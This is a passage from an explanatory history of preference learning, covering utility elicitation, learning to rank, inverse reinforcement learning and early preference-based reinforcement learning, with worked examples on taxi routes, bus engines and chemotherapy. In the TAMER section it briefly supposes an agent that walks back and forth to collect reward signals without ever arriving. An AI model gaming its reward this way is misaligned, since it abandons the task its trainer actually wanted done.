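0.29p₂ + t₁ + t₂ ≥ 0.05

where 0.05 is the smallest difference that Siskos counts as a preference. The traveller ranks the two metro routes equally, so their utilities must be equal. In case no additive function fits the whole ranking, the computer also allows an error in each option's utility and minimizes the sum of the errors. In this example the sum is zero, and many different functions fit. The last two columns of the table give the utilities from two of them, one with as much weight as possible on price and the other with as much as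 possible on time. The express bus in the last row is an extra option that the traveller has not ranked.

| Option | Price | Minutes | Chance of a seat | Rank | Utility, most weight on price | Utility, most weight on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban train | 3 | 10 | little | 1 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| Metro route 1 | 4 | 20 | great | 2 | 0.938 | 0.100 |
| Metro route 2 | 2 | 20 | none | 2 | 0.938 | 0.100 |
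| Bus | 6 | 40 | none | 3 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Taxi | 30 | 30 | great | 4 | 0.025 | 0.000 |
| Express bus | 16 | 10 | none | – | 0.800 | 1.000 |

Price accounts for 94 per cent of the weight in the first function and 5 per cent in the second. Both reproduce the traveller's ranking exactly, but the first ranks the express bus above only the taxi, while the second ties it with the train. Siskos averages these two functions with a third that favours comfort, which would put the express bus second.

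In *Ordinal regression revisited*, Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008) argue that picking one function from the many that fit is arbitrary. Their method keeps them all and produces two rankings. In the necessary ranking, one option is at least as good as another only if every function that fits agrees. In the possible ranking, one such function is enough. The train is necessarily at least as good as the express bus, because it is cheaper, just as fast and more likely to have a seat. The express bus and the ordinary bus are each possibly better than the other, so the method leaves them unordered until the traveller makes another comparison that settles their order.

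Additivity also lets an analyst use trade-offs to measure the gaps in utility between options. If a cheaper ticket exactly makes up for ten more minutes of travel, the two changes in utility are equal in size. With enough comparisons of this kind, only the zero and unit of the utility scale remain arbitrary. But these comparisons don't involve risk, so the resulting utilities, like Bradley-Terry scores, may mislead an adviser when outcomes are uncertain.

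### Choosing the next question

Chajewska and her colleagues considered it virtually impossible to elicit a person's exact utility function, so their program starts with a probability distribution over the patient's utilities, estimated from the utility functions of earlier patients. It finds the strategy with the highest expected utility under that distribution and recommends it if the expected loss, compared with the best strategy for this patient, is small enough. Otherwise, the patient answers the question expected to improve the decision most, and the program updates the distribution and repeats the process. Researchers call this kind of questioning preference elicitation.

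Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, defines the worth of a question precisely. Let P be the current distribution over the person's utility function, and let V(P) be the expected utility of the best decision under P. If the person gives answer r to question q, the distribution becomes P_r. The expected value of information is

EVOI(q) = Σ_r Pr(r | q, P) V(P_r) − V(P)

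This is the expected utility of deciding after hearing the answer minus the expected utility of deciding now. It is zero if no answer would change the decision.

The robot again chooses between the high street and a canal path that is open 60 per cent of the time, and it takes the ring road if the path is closed. The canal path has a utility of 1 and the ring road 0, so trying the path has an expected utility of 0.6. This time, the shopkeeper's utility for the high street is unknown, and the robot's software treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The high street's expected utility is therefore 0.5, so if the robot asks nothing, it should try the canal path.

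The software could first ask whether the shopkeeper would rather have the high street for certain or a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the canal path and a 40 per cent chance of the ring road. The shopkeeper has a 40 per cent chance of choosing the high street. In that case its utility lies between 0.6 and 1, with an average of 0.8, and the robot should take it. If the shopkeeper chooses the gamble, the robot should try the canal path, which has an expected utility of 0.6. The expected utility after asking is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68, so the question is worth 0.08. The same calculation gives the value of questions with other probabilities.

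| Chance of the canal path in the question | Chance that the shopkeeper chooses the high street | Expected utility after asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.600 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.675 | 0.075 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.680 | 0.080 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.635 | 0.035 |

The 50 per cent question cuts the range of possible utilities in half, which makes it the best single question for measuring the utility itself. The 60 per cent question is slightly more useful for the decision, because either answer settles it. After the 50 per cent question, a shopkeeper who chooses the high street might still have a utility between 0.5 and 0.6, in which case the canal path would be better. Chajewska and her colleagues proved that, when the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the best question about an outcome is always at a point where two strategies are equally good, so the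 program has only a limited number of questions to compare. Boutilier also gives each question a penalty for the time and effort of answering it. If the penalty for interrupting the shopkeeper is more than 0.08, the robot should take the canal path without asking.

Chajewska and her colleagues tested their program on utility functions that researchers had elicited from 51 pregnant women. They estimated the starting distribution from four fifths of the women and used the rest as test patients. With a loose stopping rule, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the age they assumed for the mother. The average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter rule required 5.9 to 9.0 questions and reduced the average loss to 0.001 to 0.015. Most questions were well away from the point of indifference, which should make them easier to answer.

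These savings are impressive for a problem with 108 outcomes, but the averages include some poor recommendations. The largest loss was 0.28 under the loose rule and 0.087 under the strict one. The program also treats every answer as correct, although people make mistakes in these interviews.

Boutilier's model allows for mistaken answers and corrects a flaw in choosing questions one at a time. In his main example, six outcomes form a circle. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes, with utilities of about 0.95, and dislikes the other four, with utilities of about 0.05, but the program starts without information about which two the user likes. Six of the available decisions are gambles, one for each neighbouring pair, with an even chance of either outcome. A seventh decision is safe, with a utility of about 0.75. At first each gamble has an expected utility of 0.35, so the safe decision is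 best.

If the program asks about outcome 1 and the user likes it, the other favourite must be outcome 2 or outcome 6. The gamble on 1 and 2 is then worth ½ × 0.95 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.725, still less than 0.75. If the user dislikes outcome 1, no gamble has an expected utility above 0.5. Neither answer would change the decision, so by the formula the question has no value, and neither does any other single question. A program that looks only one question ahead therefore recommends the safe decision at once. But at most three correctly answered questions would identify the favourite pair and raise the expected utility to 0.95. Boutilier's experiment subtracted 0.02 per question, so the user would still gain at least 0.14 over the safe decision.

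Boutilier solves this by planning the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of acting step by step when the true state is hidden. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function, and at each step the program either asks another question or ends the interview with a decision. Even with only four outcomes, the main stage of the computation took more than three hours. Because the solution was approximate, the program sometimes got stuck in loops or asked pointless questions.

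Both approaches need a starting distribution over utilities, which may be wrong for an unusual person. Wang and Boutilier do without one in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, choosing questions that reduce the worst possible loss. Suppose the software knows only that the high street's utility is between 0.5 and 0.8. The person could lose at most 0.1 in utility by choosing the high street instead of trying the canal path, and at most 0.2 by doing the reverse, so the high street is the cautious choice. However, this rule gives an unlikely utility function as much influence as a likely one.

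### From comparisons to search results

Users can't be interviewed before every search, so a search engine has to learn from the evidence already available and apply what it learns to new pages and queries. Machine learning researchers therefore concentrated on generalizing from comparisons, and usually took the comparisons as given.

According to Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, Gerald Tesauro was the first to formalize learning a utility function from comparisons of objects. He published his method, "comparison training", in 1989 and applied it to backgammon. He trained a neural network on pairs of positions, each pair labeled with the better one. The network had two identical halves, one for each position. After training, one half could score any position by itself, although the training data contained no scores. In 2005, researchers at Microsoft trained a similar network, RankNet, for web search.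 They converted the difference between two scores into a probability using the Bradley-Terry formula.

William Cohen, Robert Schapire and Yoram Singer took a different approach in *Learning to Order Things* (1999). Their program learns to predict which of two objects should come first, then looks for the order that agrees best with its predictions. Suppose it puts A before B with a confidence of 0.9, B before C with 0.8, and C before A with 0.6. No order can satisfy all three predictions. The order A, B, C satisfies the two strongest and has the highest total, 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.1, where 0.4 is the remaining confidence that A comes before C. A computer can easily check all six orders of three objects, but ten objects have more than 3.6 million, and no known method finds the best order quickly for every large set. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier note that simple voting, which adds up each object's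 confidences, often comes close. In this example it gives A 1.3, B 0.9 and C 0.8, which is the same order.

In *Optimizing Search Engines Using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Thorsten Joachims derived comparisons from users' clicks on search results, which required no extra effort from the users. Because people tend to click on results near the top of the list, a click is poor evidence that a page is good in absolute terms, but it is better evidence of a relative preference. Someone who clicks on the fifth result has probably looked at the results above it and passed over those they did not click. Joachims therefore treated a clicked result as preferred to every unclicked result above it. If a user clicks on the second and fifth results, this rule produces four pairs: the second over the first, and the fifth over the first, third and fourth. It does not compare the second with the fifth, since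 the user clicked both, or use the results below the fifth, which the user may never have seen.

Joachims scored each page with a weighted sum of features, such as how well its title matches the query. One page scores higher than another if the weighted sum of the differences between their features is positive. Each preference pair therefore becomes an ordinary classification example, and the program looks for weights that give the right sign for as many pairs as possible.

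Click data has its own bias. Every pair from Joachims's rule puts a lower result above a higher one, so reversing the whole list would satisfy them all. The pairs are therefore evidence only of where the current order may be wrong. Users also decide whether to click from a title and a short extract, before reading the page, so the rule can record a preference for a page with a misleading title even when the people who clicked on it soon regretted it. Sen's objection that choice and preference differ applies to clicks at least as much as to purchases.

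### Three ranking tasks

By 2010 researchers were using "ranking" for several problems. In their book *Preference Learning*, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier distinguished three, according to what the training data contains and what the program has to order.

| Task | Training data | Prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label ranking | Cases, each with preferences between some labels from a fixed set | An order of all the labels for a new case | Ordering types of holiday apartment for a new customer from the customer's age and other characteristics |
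| Instance ranking | Cases, each with one of several graded labels | An order of new cases, best first | Ordering conference papers after learning from papers marked reject, weak reject, weak accept or accept |
| Object ranking | Pairs of objects, with the better one marked | An order of any new set of objects | Ordering web pages after learning from clicks |

The shopkeeper's problem is object ranking, because the robot has to learn from the features of three routes how to order other routes. If the same three routes served many shops, predicting how the owner of a new shop would rank them would be label ranking. If the shopkeeper had marked past deliveries poor, fair or good, ordering new deliveries by quality would be instance ranking.

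The tasks also differ in how researchers measure mistakes. In instance ranking, they typically count the pairs in which the program ranks a lower-grade case above a higher-grade one, so a program can do well without assigning any case to its correct grade. In object ranking, errors near the top often count for more, because few people look past the first ten search results.

These definitions are so broad that ordinary classification is a special case of label ranking, in which the correct label is "preferred" to each of the others. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier's examples of label ranking include ordering genes by how active they are and ordering learning algorithms by how well they suit a set of data. In this part of machine learning, a preference can be any fact about how items should be ordered, and the methods work equally well whether or not the order reflects a person's wishes.

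### Learning pairs or learning scores

A program can perform any of the three tasks by learning to compare pairs or by learning a utility function. For label ranking with ten labels, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier's method trains 45 small models, one for each pair of labels, and combines their predictions for a new case by weighted voting. The alternative is to train ten utility functions, one for each label, and sort the labels by their scores. Each pairwise model is easier to learn because it only has to separate two labels, while the utility functions have to satisfy all the comparisons at once.

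Utility functions are more practical when there are many objects to order. Scoring 1,000 web pages with a utility function takes 1,000 calculations, whereas comparing every pair takes 499,500 and may still leave cycles to resolve. A utility function can also score a single page or game position on its own. But it cannot reproduce cycles like those Tversky found.

Stronger assumptions make learning even easier, if they are true. Suppose four yes-or-no attributes describe each object, which makes 16 possible objects and about 20 trillion possible rankings. If the person compares objects on the most important attribute first and uses the next one only to break ties, as in a dictionary, only 384 rankings are possible. Very few comparisons would then identify the right one. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier warn that this assumption will rarely hold in practice, because preferences about one attribute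 often depend on another, as when the choice of wine depends on the food.

### A name for the field

In an article written around 2005, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier called preference learning a subfield of machine learning that was "still in its beginning". Several workshops on preferences and ranking followed. In the preface to their 2010 book, which they describe as the first on the subject, they wrote that a new branch of machine learning was forming but had no agreed boundaries. The book covers the three ranking tasks, preferences over several attributes, search engines, and recommender systems, which often predict one customer's preferences from those of similar customers. The part on attributes includes a chapter on conjoint analysis, a method from mathematical psychology that, like UTA, represents utility as a sum. Roman Słowiński, who had worked with Greco and Mousseau on the necessary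 and possible rankings, co-wrote a chapter on object ranking.

The name therefore brought decision analysis and machine learning together around machine learning's goal of prediction. In their introduction, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier describe a range of approaches with this common aim, from preference elicitation to prediction from other customers' preferences. In a 2010 tutorial, they also stressed the field's close connections to operations research, social choice and decision theory.

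The book has no part on acting over time. The early article had argued that an agent acting on a user's behalf should reflect the user's preferences, and that AI therefore needed ways to learn them. But each task in the book ends once the program has produced a ranking. A robot's first turn determines which streets it can reach next, and the shopkeeper may care only about where that turn leads. Label ranking could in principle handle a single step, with the street corner as the case and the possible turns as the labels. But somebody would still have to supply examples of which turn was better, and to judge that they would need to know what the robot would do afterwards.

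## 1998 to 2011: reinforcement learning begins to infer rewards from behaviour

Given a reward for every step, a reinforcement learning algorithm can work out where each turn at a street corner leads and which sequence of turns earns the most reward, without examples of good turns. When reinforcement learning researchers wanted a machine to do what people like, they lacked the reward function, so they treated learning what people want as learning a reward. In the late 1990s they began trying to infer rewards from behaviour. They called this inverse reinforcement learning because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward to behaviour.

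### The missing input

It is hard to write a reward function by hand for a task such as highway driving. A good driver keeps a safe distance from the car in front, stays away from pedestrians and the kerb, and avoids changing lanes too often, and the function needs an exact weight for each of these. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify such a function. They could describe the goal in English, perhaps as "personal happiness", but an algorithm needs a formula that calculates it from the state of the road. In practice, engineers adjusted the reward until the machine behaved as they wanted.

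The AI researcher Stuart Russell stated the inverse problem in 1998, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) repeats his definition. An observer has records of an agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances and of what the agent could sense, along with a model of the environment. The observer must find the reward function that the agent is optimizing. The agent can be a person, an animal or a machine.

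An observer who only wants a machine to behave like the agent could copy the agent's policy by recording what it does in each state. Abbeel and Ng preferred to learn the reward function because, they wrote, reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The shopkeeper's robot needs only three rewards, for quiet blocks, crowded blocks and crossings, whereas a policy needs a separate entry for each combination of corner and destination. If roadworks close a street, many of those entries become wrong, but the three rewards still apply. This advantage depends on a few features covering everything the shopkeeper cares about. If the shopkeeper had a separate reason for liking or avoiding each street, the reward function would need a number for every street.

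### Many rewards for one behaviour

Andrew Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A policy is optimal if the agent can never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. Suppose the reward depends only on the current state. The agent then collects the same reward now whatever it does next, so only the value of the next state matters. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the resulting condition:

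P₁V ≥ PₐV for every other action a

Here V lists the value of each state under the policy. P₁ contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy's action, and Pₐ contains the same probabilities for action a. The inequality must hold in every state. Since the value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where R lists the rewards and I is the identity matrix. Substituting this into the condition gives

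(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Suppose a cat can choose at each step whether to be in the left-hand or the right-hand room next. It always moves to the right-hand room and stays there. The value of the right-hand room is R(right)/(1 − γ), because the cat collects the same reward forever. The value of the left-hand room is R(left) + γR(right)/(1 − γ), because the cat leaves after one step. The condition requires the first value to be at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

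R(right) ≥ R(left)

Rewards of 1 for the right-hand room and 0 for the left therefore explain the cat's behaviour, and so do 1,000 and −1,000. Rewards of 5 for both rooms also satisfy the condition, since a cat that doesn't care where it is loses nothing by staying on the right. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal. Watching the cat longer would not help, because the observer already knows what it does in both rooms. According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), Russell noticed in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, a problem that later researchers studied more generally.

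Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that makes the observed action better than the next best one by as much as possible. They found it with linear programming, which UTA also uses. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the cat gets 1 for the right-hand room and −1 for the left. They also added an adjustable penalty on the size of the rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains this as a way to favour reward functions that are non-zero in only a few states. These rules, rather than the cat's behaviour, exclude the constant reward. A cat with only a slight preference for the right-hand room would get the same rewards.

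### Matching behaviour without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng found that a machine can perform as well as an expert without learning the expert's reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w · φ(s). The expected return of a policy π is then the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals:

expected return = w · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

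They call μ(π) the policy's feature expectations. Suppose a human courier takes the canal path on six days out of ten and the high street on the other four. With no discounting, an average trip has 4.4 quiet blocks, 0.8 crowded blocks and no crossings. At rewards of −1, −3 and −5 respectively, the average return is −6.8. A robot with the same averages also gets −6.8, and its return would still equal the courier's under any other weights, so the engineers can match the courier's return without knowing the true weights.

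Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and then repeats two steps:

- It looks for weights that make the expert better than every policy found so far, by as large a margin as possible.
- It treats those weights as a reward and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for them.

The algorithm stops when no weights give the expert a margin above a chosen tolerance. A person can then pick one of the policies, or the machine can choose between them at random, in proportions that bring the average feature expectations close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds and demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. The weights the algorithm finds may not match the expert's true reward.

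In a driving simulator, one of the researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, and the algorithm produced a policy that reproduced each style. The weight on collisions was −0.08 when the driver avoided other cars and 0.23 when the driver tried to hit them. In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane throughout, and the algorithm gave the right lane a weight of −0.51 and the left lane −0.28, although the demonstration contained no evidence about which was worse. The weights were good enough to reproduce the driving, but an engineer could not use them to predict which lane the driver would choose if the middle one were closed.

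### A probability for each reward

Ramachandran and Amir used "reward learning" for estimating the reward as accurately as possible, and "apprenticeship learning" for using an expert's behaviour to decide how to act. They saw reward learning as useful in its own right, for example in modelling a poker opponent who is unusually fond of certain hands. Critch's later definition of preference learning is closer to apprenticeship learning because it emphasises guiding an agent's policy.

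Their method gives every possible reward function a probability, which it updates as the expert acts. It assumes that the expert is more likely to choose actions with higher expected returns:

P(a in state s, given R) ∝ exp(αQ\*(s, a))

Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A higher α means more confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. This is a softmax rule, meaning that choice probabilities are proportional to exponentials of scores. For two actions, it is the Bradley-Terry model with αQ\* as the score.

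For the cat, the difference in Q\* between the two actions is γ(R(right) − R(left)). If γ = 1/2 and α = 2, the log-odds of going right are R(right) − R(left). Suppose the observer considers three reward functions equally likely at first, and sees the cat choose the right-hand room five times in a row.

| R(right) | R(left) | Chance of choosing right each time | Probability before | Probability after |
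|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 33% | 86% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 33% | 13% |
| 0 | 1 | 27% | 33% | 0.6% |

The constant reward is now unlikely because an indifferent cat would probably have wandered. But rewards of 11 and 10 predict the same behaviour as 1 and 0, so the relative probability of these two pairs always depends on the starting distribution. Doubling the rewards while halving α also leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. Ramachandran and Amir suggest choosing a starting distribution to suit the problem, such as one in which most states have rewards near zero.

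They also proved that an apprentice should average the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and follow the best policy for that average. This works because the expected return of any fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards. They further showed that Ng and Russell's method finds the most probable reward under one particular starting distribution, if the expert acts optimally and the observer knows the whole policy. Choi and Kim's *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends this interpretation to most of the earlier algorithms. The tie-breaking rules in these algorithms, which had seemed merely practical, are therefore equivalent to assumptions about which rewards are likely.

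### Maximum entropy and the taxi drivers

Matching feature expectations leaves a second ambiguity, because different behaviour can produce the same averages. The back lane has four quiet blocks and one crowded one. A robot that took it on eight days out of ten and the canal path on the other two would average 4.4 quiet blocks and 0.8 crowded ones, the same as the courier, who never used the lane.

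Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider all the probability distributions over paths that match the averages, and choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that favours particular paths as little as possible. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution has the form

P(path) = exp(return of the path) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The log-odds of one path over another equal the difference in their returns, so this is the Bradley-Terry model again, with whole paths as the options. To find the weights, the program maximizes the probability of the demonstrated paths. At the maximum, the model's feature averages equal the observed ones, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds.

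If the canal path, the back lane and the high street are the only routes, the model assigns them probabilities of 44, 32 and 24 per cent from the courier's averages. The back lane gets almost a third, although the courier never took it, because the model uses only the averages, which do not rule it out. The model would need an extra feature to capture whatever kept the courier away.

The maximum entropy model also differs from Ramachandran and Amir's in how it treats branching roads. Suppose three equally good paths lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. Ziebart and colleagues give each path a probability of one third. A model in which the traveller chooses one action at a time splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate path gets one half and the others get a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues object that such a model can make the best path less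 likely than a worse one just because the best path has more junctions. But if the two paths that share a road differ only in which side of a small square they pass, they are like the red and blue buses in the objection to Luce's axiom, and the uneven split seems more plausible.

They tested the models on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who drove more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. The researchers represented the road network with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and described each path with 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. After discarding trips that were circular, noisy or too short, they trained the models on a fifth of the rest and tested them on the other 7,403. Each model had to predict a trip's route from its start and destination.

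| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched | Average log probability of the actual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action by action, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action by action, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

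Maximum margin planning is an earlier method that looks for rewards under which the demonstrated route scores clearly higher than the alternatives. The maximum entropy model did best on every measure. It matched only about one percentage point more of the distance than the highest-reward route from the action-by-action model, but judging by the difference in log probability, it typically gave the actual route almost three times as much probability as that model did. It also did better than predicting the fastest route, which suggests that the drivers cared about more than travel time.

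The experiment tested only prediction, but Ziebart and colleagues also wanted to recommend routes. They fitted a single set of weights to all 25 drivers, so those weights may not describe any one of them. For a recommendation to suit a new driver, that driver must also want what the taxi drivers wanted.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

An economist had solved a very similar problem more than ten years before Russell stated his. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher could keep or replace each bus's engine. Replacing an engine too early wasted money, while waiting too long risked breakdowns and unhappy passengers. Operations researchers usually started from the costs and calculated the best policy. Rust called his the "inverse" problem because he inferred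 the costs from ten years of decisions about 104 buses.

In Rust's model, Zurcher's reward for the month depends on his decision:

keep: −c(x) + ε₀  
replace: −RC − c(0) + ε₁

Here x is the mileage since the last replacement, c(x) is the running cost at that mileage, including the cost of passengers' annoyance, and RC is the cost of a replacement. The terms ε₀ and ε₁ stand for things that Zurcher knew and Rust did not, such as a driver's report that the bus was running smoothly or a shortage of space in the workshop. Without them, the model would predict that Zurcher replaced every engine at the same mileage, but he actually replaced them at mileages ranging from about 82,000 to 387,000.

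Rust assumed that these hidden terms follow an extreme value distribution, the same assumption that turns Thurstone's model into the Bradley-Terry model. The probability of each decision is then

P(i, given x) = exp(u(x, i) + βEV(x, i)) / Σⱼ exp(u(x, j) + βEV(x, j))

where u is the known part of this month's reward, β is the discount factor and EV is the expected value of everything that follows. Economists call this a dynamic discrete choice model. To fit it, Rust's program guesses the costs, calculates EV for that guess, and checks how probable Zurcher's decisions would be. It then adjusts the guess and repeats the calculation until it can't make the decisions any more probable. On an IBM personal computer, each check took about four minutes.

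Rust could estimate only how running costs rise with mileage, because adding a constant to the cost of every option would not change any decision. He therefore set the cost at zero miles to zero. The scale of the costs was also arbitrary, so he used the actual price of a replacement engine to convert them to dollars. His estimates imply that in the newer buses, an engine with 200,000 miles on it cost about $156 a month more to run than a new one, compared with about $68 more in the older buses. The estimates are imprecise, but the difference would explain why Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines sooner even though those engines cost more.

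These figures assume that Zurcher planned far ahead, with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999. Rust also fitted a model in which Zurcher considered only the current month. In that model, the extra cost at 200,000 miles rises to about $5,000 a month for the newer buses, because nothing less would persuade someone so short-sighted to pay for a new engine. The far-sighted model fitted the data better, but not overwhelmingly. If Zurcher had been short-sighted, a difference in fit this large would have arisen by chance about 3 per cent of the time for the newer buses and 5 per cent for the older ones. A replication, *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, corrected discrepancies in the data and got essentially the same probabilities. The same decisions can imply costs that differ by a factor of more than 30, depending on how far ahead the observer assumes the person looks.

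A common modern form of inverse reinforcement learning gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat (2026) shows that this form leads to the same softmax probabilities and the same equations for the value of each state as the economists' model. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out to prove that the two are the same model.

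However, the two explanations of unexpected choices have different consequences for a machine that acts on the result. In Rust's model, Zurcher replaces an engine unusually early because he knows something that Rust does not, and the decision is optimal. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, an expert who departs from the best action has made a mistake. A machine would help by correcting a mistake, but it could do harm by overruling a decision based on information it lacks. Both models give the same choice probabilities, so those probabilities can't show which explanation is right.

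### Inverse reinforcement learning as preference elicitation

Ramachandran and Amir had briefly mentioned a connection between inverse reinforcement learning and preference elicitation. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) made it explicit in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*. They start from the decision analysts' task of finding a person's utility function, and assume that the utility of a course of action is its discounted return. Inverse reinforcement learning then becomes a form of preference elicitation in which the observer learns from a record of behaviour and doesn't choose the questions.

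In an uncertain environment, choosing an action means choosing between gambles. In the mazes that Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used, a move succeeded with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise took the agent to a random neighbouring square. An agent that takes a longer route to avoid a trap shows how much risk it will accept, much as a patient does in a standard gamble. Under a softmax rule, inconsistency in the agent's choices is also evidence of how strong its preferences are. Using such a rule therefore assumes that this measure of strength agrees with the one from gambles. Davidson and Marschak had regarded that agreement as a question for experiments.

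Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use one probability distribution for the agent's reward function and another for how its policy depends on that reward. The second includes an unknown number for how reliably the agent picks the best action, which their program estimates together with the reward. The program can therefore infer what a clumsy agent was trying to do and find a policy that does it better. If the cat chooses the right-hand room on four steps out of five, a program that copied the cat would spend a fifth of its time on the left, whereas theirs would infer a preference for the right-hand room and stay there.

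They tested this on randomly generated environments, 100 mazes and 100 problems of a more abstract kind. The simulated agents followed a softmax rule with varying reliability. The simpler of their two methods consistently found policies that scored higher than the agent's own on the agent's reward function, even when the agent was already close to optimal. On average, Ng and Russell's method, Ramachandran and Amir's method and a third method based on game theory did not improve on the agent's policy.

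This test favours the method, because the simulated agents made mistakes in the way the method assumes. A real cat might go to the left-hand room one step in five because its water bowl is there. If the observer's model left out thirst, the program would count those visits as mistakes, and its improved policy would keep the cat from drinking.

Treating the problem as preference elicitation also makes clear that a sum of rewards is only one form a utility function can take. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis give the example of someone collecting gold coins in a maze with traps, whose utility is the logarithm of the number of coins if they get out and zero otherwise. A fixed reward for each coin cannot represent this, because each further coin adds less utility than the one before and the coins are worth nothing if the person never gets out. A reward given at the exit can, but only if the state includes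 the number of coins collected.

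## 2009 to 2017: comparisons become a source of reward

Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone who can already do the task. People can't show a robot with many unfamiliar joints how to move each one, but they can often tell good behaviour from bad when they see it. In the late 2000s, reinforcement learning researchers began training agents on such judgements. At first people scored the agent's behaviour. From 2011 they compared one piece of behaviour with another, which brought preference learning and reinforcement learning together.

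### Scores from a trainer

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) describes a framework for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A person watches the agent and sends it positive or negative signals. A program learns to predict the signal for each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted signal. In Tetris, the agent cleared an average of more than 50 lines by its third game, about ten times faster than the best programs that learned without a trainer. The trainers needed no technical knowledge. For the experiments in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), they practiced for about ten minutes and then trained the agent for about fifteen.

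In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (2009), Knox, Fasel and Stone distinguish this "human reinforcement" from the reward that comes from the environment. When the shopkeeper praises the robot, he is judging a whole decision, including where it leads, whereas a reward covers only one step. The difference matters if an agent adds the signals up. Suppose the shopkeeper gives the robot +1 for each block towards the customer's house and no signal when it walks the other way. A TAMER agent takes the turn with the highest predicted signal, so it reaches the house. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that treated the signals as rewards could get a higher total by walking back and forth, earning +1 on every second block and never arriving.

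### Ranking a robot's attempts

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, wanted to train swarms of small, unreliable robots. Simulating a swarm is expensive, because the cost grows faster than the number of robots, and real robots differ from one another because of manufacturing tolerances. As the same researchers explain in *APRIL* (2012), an expert can hardly write a reward function for a swarm or demonstrate what it should do, but can often still rank its attempts. Their 2011 method repeats four steps:

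1. The robot demonstrates a candidate policy.
2. The expert ranks it against earlier ones.
3. A program uses the rankings to estimate the return of other policies.
4. The robot uses these estimates to build new candidates.

To make the estimates, the program groups similar states into clusters and describes each attempt by the share of time the robot spent in each cluster. It then uses the kind of algorithm that Joachims applied to clicks to look for weights on these shares that reproduce the expert's rankings. Akrour and colleagues tested the method on one robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. The weights give a utility for a whole attempt, but they do not translate directly into a reward for each step, because the shares depend on how long the attempt lasted.

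### Arbitrary rewards in medicine

Another group started from preference learning. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng et al., 2011) and *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier et al., 2012) present their work as a first step towards integrating preference learning with reinforcement learning. They argue that the numbers in a reward function are often arbitrary. In football, a corner is better than a throw-in and worse than a goal, but it is hard to say by how much.

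Their main example is a simulation of chemotherapy. Each month for six months, a program chooses a dose. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but is more toxic, and the risk of death rises with both tumour size and toxicity. The researchers who built the simulation in 2009 had trained a policy on it with ordinary reinforcement learning. They had to choose four thresholds and eight scores, including a reward of −60 for a patient's death, and they noted that these choices strongly influenced the results. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that infinite rewards break the standard algorithms, so somebody has to pick a finite penalty for death even if avoiding it should come before everything else.

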